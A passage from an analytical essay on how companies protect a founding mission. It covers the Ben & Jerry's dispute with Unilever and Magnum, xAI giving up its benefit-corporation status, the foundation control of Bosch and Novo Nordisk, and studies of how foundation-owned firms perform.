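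The directors sued again in November 2024. They allege that Unilever blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and, in January 2025, a post for Inauguration Day because it mentioned Donald Trump. They also say that Unilever told them in March 2025 that it would replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, and gave them four days to respond. According to *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, Unilever denied any censorship and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily. Even on the directors' account, the contract gave them little basis to challenge his replacement, because it required Unilever to consult them about the chief executive but not to obtain their agreement.

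Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a stake of just under 20%. Within about ten days, according to the directors, Magnum adopted a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, along with a new code of conduct that directors had to sign. The term limit removed three directors, including Mittal, who had joined in 2008. Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former head of the company's social mission work whom the directors had nominated. The directors say Magnum's chief executive had called his appointment "excellent news" only days earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight sitting board members had left by January 23, 2026. The two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever.

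### Disqualified but not removed

The agreement barred the owner from removing independent directors but not from changing the qualifications for the role. Its only eligibility rule excluded directors who had tried to obstruct the sale in 2000. Magnum treats the term limit as a lawful change to the company's bylaws. VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* quotes a statement in which Magnum called its changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and with standard corporate governance. The directors reply that a disqualification that ends someone's service counts as removal. They cite an 1879 New York case holding that a company cannot use its bylaws to take away a right it has granted by contract.

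The directors have the stronger argument in substance, because a promise not to remove people gives them little protection if whoever made it can redefine who qualifies. Nine-year limits are common in corporate governance, but the agreement did not contain one, and Magnum counted years served before the limit existed. One more sentence in the 2000 agreement could have required the independent directors' consent to any new qualification, which would have left much less to litigate.

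Section 6.14 also lets Class I directors fill vacancies in their own class but has no rule for when none are left. The omission is odd because the same agreement does have one for the short period between Unilever's purchase of the shares and the completion of the merger. If every independent director had left during that time, the remaining directors would have had to appoint three people unconnected with either company.

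In late August 2026 the company named three new independent directors. Mirza (2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*) reports that they have experience in fields such as civil rights, economic equity and free speech. The dispute is over who had the right to choose them. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added them improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement.

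### Who can sue for the mission

A few days before those appointments, on August 21, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan had dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The main issue was who could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. The directors had argued that if they could not, Unilever's promises were illusory, because only Unilever and a chief executive it chose could enforce them.

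In a passage quoted by DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026), Castel acknowledged that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting the directors' power to sue. But he held that the agreement listed the board's powers exhaustively and that suing for the company was not among them. The ruling means that, as the agreement stands, these plaintiffs cannot ask a court on the company's behalf to decide whether Unilever respected the board's authority, and it does not establish that Unilever did so.

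The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, which fits the right Section 9.07 gave individual directors over removals. They can also pursue the payments they say Unilever missed under the 2022 settlement. Both claims rest on narrower, more concrete promises, which have survived better in court than the broad promise about the social mission.

In counterclaims filed on September 4, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour, of appointing friends to the board over independent candidates, and of channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she had founded. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) also reports her lawyers' reply that the accusations are an attempt to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights. The directors say an audit of the foundation found no wrongdoing,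 but that Unilever has refused to give them the report. No court has ruled on the accusations. If they are true, they illustrate Fried and Reiter's objection to mission guardians who appoint themselves, since the agreement gave the owner no way to remove a director for misconduct unless the other directors asked for it.

Magnum also says the brand is thriving. Its figures, reported in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026), show sales up 9% so far in 2026, on revenue of more than $1 billion. The current chief executive, Jochanan Senf, told Brady that the management team runs the business and that the company can still pursue its social mission under the present set-up. The sales figures are consistent with Magnum's view that the old board was a hindrance, but they are equally consistent with the board having made little difference to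 sales.

The foundation may close before the case is decided. In July it warned that its operations were at risk, while Magnum told Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, that it was "firmly committed" to providing funding. In August the company signalled that it would replace the foundation. By December 1 the foundation was saying it would close by the end of the year because Magnum had cut its funding, an account Magnum calls a "mischaracterization". Under the merger agreement, the board allocates the charitable money, so the dispute over who sits on the board is also about which charity receives it.

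The owners did not need to amend the agreement to do any of this. The people who interpreted the mission lost their seats, and most of those who wanted to defend it in court had no right to sue. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers now ask whether the structure was ever built to last. It worked for about twenty years, but mainly while Unilever was willing to accept it.

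### xAI drops its benefit status

The xAI case is simpler, and much less of it is public. Musk's company incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's counterpart to Delaware's PBC. Peterson, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, described the choice as following the example of OpenAI and Anthropic. The stated purpose, quoted in The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". It did not mention AI or AI safety. The Decoder also reported that Nevada required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, which is more than Delaware requires of a PBC.

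In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing Nevada state records, that xAI had given up its benefit status by May 9, 2024. The company had not announced the change, and Fortune (2025) still listed it among AI companies with benefit status in May 2025, a year later. The change was on the public record, but for fifteen months the record was of little use to outsiders because hardly anyone seems to have checked it. Musk was meanwhile suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission.

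xAI has given no public reason for the change. It announced a $6 billion funding round later in May 2024, so one possibility is that investors preferred an ordinary company, although the timing is the only evidence for this. There is some evidence that the form need not put investors off. McDonnell (2026), in *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, cites research by Michael Dorff and co-authors which found that benefit corporations had been relatively successful in attracting ordinary venture capital. Anthropic has also raised very large sums as a PBC.

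xAI merged with Musk's social media company X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired the combined business in February 2026. By then there was no benefit purpose left for the SpaceX merger to remove. Musk still describes xAI's aim as understanding the universe, but that is a slogan that no shareholder or member of the public can enforce. Keeping the status until 2026 would probably have changed little. As the only shareholder, SpaceX could have dropped the purpose by its own vote, and nobody else could have sued over it.

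### No count of companies that leave

Nobody appears to have published a count of companies that have given up benefit status, in Delaware or elsewhere. WSGR puts the number of publicly traded PBCs at 15 and the number of private ones in the thousands, but the share that have given up the status can't be calculated without that count. Comparing lists of PBCs from different years would not supply it, because companies also drop off for other reasons. Faegre Drinker's *Shareholder proposals requesting conversion to public benefit corporations* named the ten that were publicly traded in August 2021. Two of them later dropped off for reasons other than a shareholder vote to abandon the public benefit. A competitor bought the biotechnology company Zymergen in 2022, and the indoor farming company AppHarvest went bankrupt in 2023.

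For private companies, a researcher would have to check charter amendments one company at a time. Departures may have become more common since Delaware made them easier in 2020, or they may still be rare.

McDonnell proposes spending less effort on defining what directors must weigh and more on who the directors are and whom they answer to. Ben & Jerry's is a partial test of that idea, with a discouraging result. Its independent directors had real authority over the mission and chose their own successors, but they held no voting shares, and the company that held those shares wrote the rules on who could be a director.

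## Bosch and Novo Nordisk: control by foundations

Bosch and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk protect their purposes by controlling who can hold the votes. An investor who bought every Novo Nordisk share on the stock market still could not elect a director, and Bosch's shares are not publicly traded. Both companies have been under severe commercial pressure since 2024, which provides some evidence of what their owners protect when money is short.

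### Bosch: one body gets the money, another votes

Robert Bosch opened his workshop in Stuttgart in 1886 and died in 1942. He left what Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Foundation, Facts & Figures Report 2025* (2026) calls a dual mandate to secure the company's continued existence and carry on his charitable work. According to the steward-ownership site stewards.gr, his will outlined three possible ownership structures, and his executors chose among them. In 1964, most of the shares passed from his heirs to a charitable company now called Robert Bosch Stiftung (*Stiftung* is German for foundation). The Stiftung transferred the voting rights to a separate partnership, now called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, or industrial trust.

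Bosch's *Corporate profile 2026* (2026) reports that the Stiftung holds about 94% of the capital but no votes, while the Industrietreuhand holds about 93% of the votes and 0.01% of the capital. The founder's descendants have the other 7% of the votes. Bosch's nominal capital is roughly €1.19 billion, so the Industrietreuhand controls a group with sales of €91 billion through a stake with a face value of about €120,000.

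Robert Bosch's descendants used to have a substantial claim on the profits too. In December 2020 they announced that they would give their 7.4% of the capital to two non-profit bodies and keep only 0.001%, which still carries their votes (Robert Bosch Stiftung, 2020). Nearly all of Bosch's dividend therefore now goes to charity, and no private person would make a fortune if the company were sold.

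The Stiftung stands to gain from a sale of its stake in Bosch. Bosch had equity of €48.4 billion at the end of 2025, and the Stiftung's 94% share of that is about €45 billion. If the Stiftung could sell its stake for that sum and earn 2% a year on the proceeds, it would have about €900 million a year to spend. It spent €195 million in 2025. A charity that cared only about its hospital, schools and peace projects would have good reason to sell, but the Stiftung has no vote. The partners of the Industrietreuhand have the votes and would gain almost nothing from a sale.

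The separation also frees the charity from answering for the business. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* quotes Hans Merkle, then Bosch's chief executive, who wrote in 1972 that the Stiftung could work for the common good "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices as such". Merkle meant this as an advantage, and for a grant-maker it probably is one, but it also leaves the part of Bosch with a social purpose no say in how the company treats its workers, customers or suppliers.

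### Who sits in the Industrietreuhand

The partners are Bosch leaders and business people from outside the company. The managing partner, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, also chairs Bosch's supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. Stefan Hartung was a partner while he was chief executive, and his successor, Christian Fischer, was already a partner as deputy, according to Bosch's June 2026 announcement of the change. The partners appear to choose their own successors.

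Bosch's top managers therefore belong to the body that votes on who oversees them. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board of a company this large, which is a real check. But the Industrietreuhand's managing partner chairs the board and has the casting vote in a tie. If the executives and the partners shared a mistaken view of the business, no outside shareholder could overrule them.

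The outside partners offer some protection, and Bosch seems to take their independence seriously. Gerd Chrzanowski, who runs the retailer Schwarz Group, left the Industrietreuhand in March 2026 because Schwarz's business increasingly overlapped with Bosch's. Bosch described his departure as a precaution against conflicts of interest. Alexander Birken, who chairs the supervisory board of the retailer Otto Group, replaced him.

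Hartung's departure is harder to interpret. More and Orusov, in *Bosch names Christian Fischer as CEO in unexpected leadership change*, reported for Reuters that Bosch had renewed his contract for five years only the previous October. Bosch's announcement describes the decision as his own, taken in close consultation and agreement with the shareholders, which here means mainly the Industrietreuhand. Outsiders can't tell whether the Industrietreuhand pushed him out or was sorry to lose him. A listed company would have had to answer investors' questions about his departure.

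### A small dividend

Bosch keeps most of what it earns. Its annual report, the *Geschäftsbericht 2024*, shows a dividend of €170 million for 2023, or 6% of the €2.64 billion profit after tax, and €186 million for 2024, or 14% of €1.33 billion. According to Bosch, the dividend for 2025 rose to €289 million, but that is still only about 0.3% of sales. The company spent about 27 times as much on research and development.

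The Stiftung depends heavily on payments from Bosch but can't vote to increase them. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht 31. Dezember 2025*, its audited accounts, records €166 million from Bosch in 2025 and a further €258 million due for that year's results. The Stiftung's largest investment outside Bosch is a fund with a book value of just under €300 million. Since 1964 the Stiftung has spent more than €2.7 billion on charitable work, roughly a third of what Bosch spends on research in a single year.

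The structure implies that the company comes first and the charity receives what the company can spare, and the figures are consistent with this. An owner who wanted to maximise charitable giving would have arranged the ownership very differently.

### What keeps the Bosch arrangement in place

Despite its name, the Stiftung is legally a limited liability company with a charitable purpose rather than a foundation. It has a share capital of €72,000. Its shareholders are the members of its board of trustees, currently eight, including the founder's grandson Christof Bosch.

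The distinction matters because German law makes a true foundation's purpose harder to change than a charitable limited company's. A true foundation, such as the Carl Zeiss Foundation, has no owners, and an authority in its home state supervises it. Under Civil Code rules that took effect in July 2023, the foundation's board needs that authority's approval to amend the founding document. The board can replace the purpose only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when the foundation can no longer fulfil it in a lasting way. A charitable limited company has no such supervisor, and its shareholders can normally amend its articles by a three-quarters vote. The tax office checks that the company spends its money on charity, and a company that removed the charitable restriction on its assets could owe up to ten years of back taxes. These tax rules protect the money from private use but not Bosch's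 independence.

The Industrietreuhand is a private partnership with 93% of the votes in Bosch. It could pass almost any change to the company's articles, although it would probably need the Stiftung's consent to cut the Stiftung's share of the profits. Its partners are bound by a partnership agreement that does not seem to be public. If they all agreed to sell Bosch or list it on the stock exchange, it isn't clear that anyone outside the partnership could stop them.

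The lock at Bosch depends less on law than on incentives and the choice of partners. The partners cannot enrich themselves by giving up control, and they presumably select successors who share their view of the founder's wishes. This has worked for more than sixty years. But a group that chooses its own members can drift, with no text to compare it against, and people outside Bosch would find out late.

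### Novo Nordisk: a quarter of the capital, three-quarters of the votes

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has both voting control of its companies and a financial stake in them. It is an enterprise foundation, a body without owners that controls a business according to a purpose set out in its articles. It wholly owns the investment company Novo Holdings, which controls two listed companies, Novo Nordisk and the enzyme maker Novonesis. Novo Holdings reports holding 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3% of its votes.

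The difference comes from two classes of shares. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share of the same face value. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which are not listed. Anyone can buy the B shares in Copenhagen or, as depositary receipts, in New York.

A vote count that Novo Nordisk (2024) published, combined with the number of B shares that Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model* gives for Novo Holdings, is enough to reproduce the percentages:

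| Holding | Face value (million kroner) | Share of capital | Votes (billion) | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shares, all held by Novo Holdings | 107.5 | 24.1% | 107.5 | 76.0% |
| B shares held by Novo Holdings | 17.8 | 4.0% | 1.8 | 1.3% |
| All other B shares | 321.3 | 71.9% | 32.1 | 22.7% |
| Total | 446.5 | 100% | 141.4 | 100% |

Nearly all the control comes from the A shares. If A shares make up a fraction *a* of the capital and each carries *k* times the votes of a B share, together they carry *ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*) of the votes. With *k* = 10 and *a* = 0.241, that is 0.76. The A shares would have a majority as long as *a* exceeded 1/(*k* + 1), or about 9% of the capital here.

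Novo Nordisk can therefore issue many more shares without the foundation losing control. If it tripled the number of B shares and sold all the new ones to outsiders, the A shares alone would still carry just over half the votes. Founders who need large amounts of outside capital may find this structure more useful than the Bosch model, which has kept Bosch off the stock market.

The foundation can choose Novo Nordisk's directors on its own, but other shareholders can block changes to the articles. Shareholders elect directors by a simple majority of votes, which Novo Holdings has alone. According to the annual report's *Corporate governance* page, amending the articles generally requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting. Novo Holdings has enough votes but only 28% of the capital, so an amendment fails if other shareholders with just over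 14% of the capital turn up and vote against it. The other shareholders can't pass an amendment without the foundation either, because together they have less than a quarter of the votes.

### The foundation's purposes and its supervisor

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's two objectives are to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities of the group's companies and to support scientific and humanitarian purposes. Its articles bar the foundation and Novo Holdings from selling the A shares. According to the foundation's website, the articles also require it to maintain a controlling interest in both Novo Nordisk and Novonesis.

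The obligation to maintain control is better drafted than most of the American clauses that courts have had to interpret, because it specifies a result rather than a list of transactions. A merger that left the foundation with a minority of the votes would breach it, regardless of what the transaction was called.

The rule against selling has to be strict because the foundation's board, unlike the voters in Bosch's Industrietreuhand, may have a reason to sell. Novo Holdings would receive the money, and the foundation could make larger grants with it. Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* acknowledges that the level of its grants depends on Novo Holdings' financial results. A sale would also spread the foundation's risk, though Novo Holdings already has other investments worth 238 billion kroner.

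The Danish Business Authority is the main enforcer of Denmark's Act on Enterprise Foundations, in force since 2015. A foundation's board can't change the articles without the authority's approval, and the authority will normally allow a change of purpose only if the existing purpose has become impossible to fulfil or clearly unsuitable. The board also needs the authority's consent for extraordinary transactions that could put the purpose at risk, and the authority can remove board members who seriously neglect their duties.

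Unlike the enforcers in Delaware, this supervisor doesn't need to own shares, and nobody can buy it out. But it supervises the foundation rather than the operating company, and it checks only whether the board has followed the law and the articles. It doesn't decide whether the foundation picked a good chairman for Novo Nordisk or whether the company charges too much for insulin. If the articles contained no rule on medicine prices, enforcing them would do nothing to limit those prices.

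### Bosch cuts more than 20,000 jobs

Bosch is the world's largest car-parts supplier, and its car business has been in trouble for several years. It announced 5,550 job cuts in November 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Industrial giant Bosch shocks Germany with plans to cut 13,000 jobs* (2025). By September 2025 the total had reached 9,000, and the company then announced another 13,000, to be made by the end of 2030, according to electrive's *Bosch to cut another 13,000 jobs in its mobility division* (2025). The combined 22,000 cuts equal about 5% of the 418,000 people Bosch employed at the end of 2024.

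Bosch attributed the cuts to weak car sales, falling demand for diesel parts, slow growth in electric and hydrogen technology, and strong price competition. Its car-parts business was missing its targets by about €2.5 billion a year. The largest cuts were in Germany, including about 3,500 jobs at Feuerbach in Stuttgart, the city where Bosch was founded. Bosch also planned to stop making connectors in nearby Waiblingen, where about 560 people worked.

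Frank Sell, who heads the works council for the car-parts business, complained that the reductions were "historically large-scale" and came with no guarantees for German sites. He wanted Bosch to spend the programme's cost on new products instead, according to Mexico Business News' *Bosch Plans 10% Workforce Cut in Germany by 2030*. Bosch went ahead, and in September 2026 it said it would cut 900 of the 1,800 jobs at its Nuremberg plant by 2029, dpa-AFX's *Bosch halbiert seine Belegschaft in Nürnberg* (2026) reported. In November it announced 750 more job cuts at Abstatt, which *Bosch streicht in Abstatt 750 Stellen* (2026) notes is a development centre, the kind of site new products depend on.

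The company had also begun to reorganise. In October it said that about 62,500 employees would move to new subsidiaries, with working conditions meant to stay the same (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Bosch ordnet Konzern neu*, 2026). Separate subsidiaries are usually easier to sell or to merge with a partner's business. But a company may have other reasons to create them, and the announcement does not set out a plan to sell.

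Bosch is not dismissing people to enrich its shareholders, most of whom are charities. The dividend for 2025 was generous, rising by €103 million, or 55%, in a year when the company set aside €2.7 billion for restructuring and its operating margin fell to 2%. But cancelling the entire dividend would have closed less than an eighth of the €2.5 billion gap.

The structure may also have added to the pressure by limiting how Bosch could raise money. Bosch says the Industrietreuhand's task is to safeguard the company's long-term existence "and in particular its financial independence". A company that wants to remain financially independent can't sell a large block of voting shares when it needs cash. Bosch told its workers that it had to finance very substantial investments in the car business largely from its own resources. With outside shareholders ready to put in more money, it might have been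 able to cut more slowly, though those shareholders might equally have demanded faster cuts.

There is little reason to think that foundation ownership caused the cuts. The suppliers Continental, Schaeffler and ZF have each announced thousands of job cuts, and Volkswagen plans to cut 35,000 jobs in Germany. These companies have very different owners, and ZF's main owner is also a foundation. Finding out whether foundation-owned companies generally dismiss fewer people would require statistical comparisons of many firms.

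The cuts do show that the lock doesn't cover jobs or places. Bosch's managers can close a plant in the founder's home region without amending any governing document. They can also argue in good faith that they are carrying out his will, because a company that loses money for long enough will not remain independent. In 2025 Bosch also completed the largest acquisition in its history, an air-conditioning business from Johnson Controls and Hitachi, and spent more than four times its operating profit on research. The group is investing in its survival, as the will requires, but some of its employees will lose their jobs before they can benefit.

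### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

The diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy had made Novo Nordisk the most valuable company in Europe. From the middle of 2024 its share price fell by more than half, as the American company Eli Lilly took sales from it and pharmacies in the United States sold cheaper copies of its drugs. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had asked for more influence over the board, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company until the end of 2016, joined board meetings as an observer.

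A new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and announced about 9,000 job cuts the following month. The foundation was still dissatisfied. The company's board, chaired by Helge Lund, proposed adding some new directors and keeping some existing ones for continuity. The foundation wanted a wider and quicker change, and Sørensen argued that the board had been too slow to understand how the American market for weight-loss drugs was developing. The two sides failed to agree, and in October Lund and six other directors said they would not stand for re-election. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair at a special meeting on November 14.

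Sørensen would have won by 77% to 23% even if every other shareholder had attended and voted against him. The directors presumably resigned instead of campaigning because they knew this. The two-thirds rule that protects minority shareholders from changes to the articles did not apply, because nobody proposed to change the articles.

Some institutional investors objected that the new board would be too close to the foundation, and that the same man would chair both the company and its controlling owner. The complaint has some force, because independent directors are supposed to look after all the shareholders, and seven of them had just left after a disagreement with the largest one. Shareholders who had put up nearly three-quarters of the capital had no effective say in who replaced them. Danish company law forbids decisions that give one shareholder an undue advantage at the others' expense,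 but electing an experienced former chief executive is unlikely to count as one.

The foundation's defenders can reply that these investors bought B shares knowing how the votes were divided, and that the foundation lost money alongside them. For every 100 kroner that Novo Nordisk's market value fell, Novo Holdings lost 28. The foundation's interests in choosing a board are probably close to those of any long-term shareholder. They diverge most if a buyer offers a high price for the whole company, because other shareholders might want to accept and the foundation would be obliged to refuse.

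The new arrangement has held so far. The annual meeting in March 2026 re-elected Sørensen and added three directors, Helena Saxon, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira, according to Novo Nordisk's published resolutions. Of the eight directors shareholders elected that day, only Kasim Kutay, the head of Novo Holdings, had served under Lund. Adding directors from outside the foundation answers some of the investors' criticism, although the foundation's votes elected them too.

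The finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, is also leaving, and in January 2027 he will take charge of the Lundbeck Foundation, another Danish enterprise foundation (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). Its holdings include a significant stake in the drug company Lundbeck. A month earlier, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post* (Jæger, 2026) had reported that Jørgensen, who lost his job as Novo Nordisk's chief executive, would become Lundbeck's chair. Within two years of leading Novo Nordisk together, one man will run the foundation and the other will chair a company it owns a stake in. Denmark is a small country with few people who have run large drug companies, but it matters if a foundation's stewards and the managers they supervise come from the same small circle, because a foundation has no shareholders to question its appointments.

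It is too early to say whether the change was good for the business, but it was a fairly clear test of the lock. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the chief executive and most of the board within about six months, although foundation owners are often suspected of being passive. As the owner, it could do this without going to court, whereas an independent director at Ben & Jerry's could only ask a court to make the owner listen.

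### Purposes that rarely cost anything

The foundation used that power to make the company more competitive. It removed directors for responding too slowly to a rival, and the new managers cut costs. Any demanding shareholder might have done the same for the same reasons. The first of the foundation's two objectives, to provide a stable basis for the group's commercial activities, gave it a reason to do this. So did the second, since a more profitable Novo Nordisk can pay for more research grants.

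Bosch's purpose works in much the same way. Surviving and staying independent can require patience, such as keeping up research through a bad year or paying a small dividend. It can also mean turning down a buyer, which costs whoever would have received the sale price. But it seldom requires the company to withhold a profitable product, charge less than customers would pay or let a competitor get ahead. The people who run Bosch and Novo Nordisk have rarely had to choose between the purpose and the business, so their record can't show how they would choose.

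Tarnwater's purpose is different, because cheap tests for village clinics cost the company money every year. If its founder had copied Bosch exactly and given the votes to a trust charged with safeguarding the company's long-term existence and financial independence, the investment fund could never have bought control. But if the trustees had come to believe that Tarnwater needed more cash to stay independent, they could have doubled the price of the tests in keeping with their duty.

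## What studies of foundation-owned companies have found

Bosch and Novo Nordisk are large, old and unusually successful, so they are poor guides to how foundation control works in general. Economists have compared several hundred foundation-owned companies, many of them in Denmark, with ordinary ones. They wanted to explain why some of these companies do well when standard theory predicts that a company will perform badly if a self-appointing board with no profit motive controls it.

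### Why theory predicts failure

The prediction goes back to the American economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, who in 1983 analysed residual claimants, the people who keep whatever is left after a company has paid its workers, suppliers and lenders. In an ordinary company these are the shareholders. If managers waste $1 million, the shareholders lose $1 million, so they have a reason to watch the managers. A foundation has no owners, and its directors lose nothing when the company wastes money. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) found that directors of Danish foundations earned a little over $13,000 a year on average, about a third of what directors of listed companies earned, and that the foundation directors' pay did not depend on profits.

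Takeovers also discipline managers in ordinary companies. If bad management depresses the share price, a bidder can buy the company cheaply and replace the managers. Nobody can do this to a company whose foundation holds most of the votes and will not sell. The foundation also has most of its wealth in one business, and it can't raise much money by selling shares without endangering its control. The theory therefore predicts higher costs, missed investments and lower returns. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School, who co-wrote most of the studies below, concedes in a review of the evidence, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018), that foundation ownership should in theory be "a recipe for disaster".

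### Stable owners, low debt and long lives

In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) studied 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. The comparison group had about 50,000 other companies in any year, most of them small, so the researchers repeated the comparisons with large companies only, and then with family-owned companies.

Foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership. The standard deviation of the largest owner's percentage stake over the period was about 3.5 percentage points lower than at other companies, after adjusting for size, profitability and other differences. Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less. Equity financed 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other companies.

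Managers also left foundation-owned companies less often, after the researchers adjusted for those companies having more managers. After a year of losses, however, foundation-owned companies lost at least as many managers as other companies did. Foundations seem to be patient owners until the company loses money. This pattern is consistent with the Novo Nordisk Foundation's behaviour in 2025, although the data don't distinguish dismissals from resignations.

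The study also scored each company from 0 to 1 on nine accounting measures of long-term behaviour, such as research spending, job cuts and the share of debt that was long-term. Foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and the others 0.46. Most of the difference came from how the companies financed themselves. On the three employee measures, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The gap in survival was much larger. Foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of lasting beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. Part of this gap is an artefact. Founders typically hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, so companies that fail early never become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues also made the comparison using only companies that had reached 30. By the age of 60, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone, compared with 80% of the others. This comparison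 is fairer, but some bias remains, because a company handed over at age 50 must already have survived to 50.

The study also counts a company as gone if it merges into another. Foundation charters often forbid a sale of control, so some of the extra survival reflects companies following that rule. This is useful evidence for a founder who wants a mission lock, because it suggests that voting control tends to stay where she puts it. But family-owned companies were not significantly more likely than foundation-owned ones to close or merge in a given year, so a committed family may keep control in place about as well for a while.

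### Market value and profitability

Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, extended this research beyond Denmark. They identified listed companies in which a foundation was the largest owner and held at least 20% of the votes, and matched them with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. The sample covers 296 companies, 97 of them foundation-owned, between 2001 and 2020, and excludes banks and utilities.

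The studies used two main measures. Tobin's q is the market value of a company's shares plus the book value of its debt, divided by the book value of its assets. A company with $100 million of assets, $20 million of debt and shares worth $140 million has a q of 1.6. A high q usually means that investors expect the company to use its assets well. Return on assets is a year's operating profit, measured here before depreciation, divided by total assets.

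| Measure | Foundation-owned companies | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tobin's q, average | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Tobin's q, median | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Return on assets, average | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Return on assets, median | 11.7% | 10.3% |

After adjusting for differences such as size, age and debt, Schröder and Thomsen put foundation-owned companies' average advantage at about 0.5 in Tobin's q and 2.8 percentage points in return on assets, the opposite of what Fama and Jensen's theory predicts. But the gap in median q is much smaller than the gap in average q, which suggests that a small number of very highly valued companies account for much of the difference. The advantage was largest in the life sciences, Novo Nordisk's industry. With a method less sensitive to extreme values, the difference in q fell to between 0.07 and 0.14. The profitability result also depends on how profit is defined.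 In one set of regressions that deducted depreciation, the adjusted advantage was only 0.3 percentage points and no longer statistically significant.

The two groups also differ in their mix of countries. Denmark supplies about a quarter of the observations of foundation-owned companies but less than 1% of the comparison group, nearly half of which comes from the United States and Japan. If Danish companies are more profitable than Japanese ones for reasons unrelated to ownership, the comparison may overstate the benefit of foundation ownership. Schröder and Thomsen report that matching companies by country as well gave consistent results. But in slides from an earlier stage of the project, titled *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, they also adjusted for country and found an advantage in return on assets of 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They summarised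 financial performance as "broadly similar".

Their findings on acquisitions changed even more. Weak oversight should let managers overpay for other companies, so the researchers checked how the buyer's share price moved when it announced a deal. In the slides, companies owned by charitable foundations did 2 to 6 percentage points worse than those owned by family foundations. In the 2025 paper, they did 2 to 3 points better. The samples of deals differed, and the slides measured each share price against its home stock market, while the paper measured all of them against an American index. Because the result changed sign under choices like these, it is weak evidence.

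The evidence that foundation ownership does not severely harm companies' financial performance is much stronger than the evidence that it improves performance. Similarly, Schröder and Thomsen call foundation ownership financially competitive but decline to call it inherently superior.

### Keeping a distance from the managers

Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008. This avoided having to match companies such as Carlsberg with similar ordinary companies. They scored each foundation out of five for its separation from the company's management. A foundation got one point each for having no more than two directors who also sat on the company's board, having its own address, owning more than one company, having a charter that named a general charitable purpose, and sharing ownership of the company with outside shareholders,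 whether private or on the stock exchange.

Companies whose foundations scored higher on managerial distance earned a significantly higher return on assets. Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, an earlier version of the work, explains that distance turns foundation directors into "virtual owners", who see the company roughly as a profit-seeking outsider would. One possible mechanism is that directors who don't run the company find it easier to criticise those who do. Another is that directors with a distinct role identify more strongly with the founder and want to preserve what he built. Hansmann and Thomsen prefer the second explanation but say their data can't separate the two.

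Distance seems to work by making the board pay more attention to profit. Even the point for charity fits this account, since a foundation needs the company to earn the money it gives away. If a founder's social mission concerns how the company itself behaves, a board that thinks like a profit-seeking owner may be poorly suited to protecting it. Distance might also help such a board resist managers who want to drop the mission, but the study didn't examine that.

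### Which companies get into the samples

Founders choose which companies to give to foundations. Hansmann and Thomsen write, "Entrepreneurs presumably do not want to create perpetual monuments to their failures." If founders give foundations only good companies, those companies could look healthy even if the foundations ran them rather badly.

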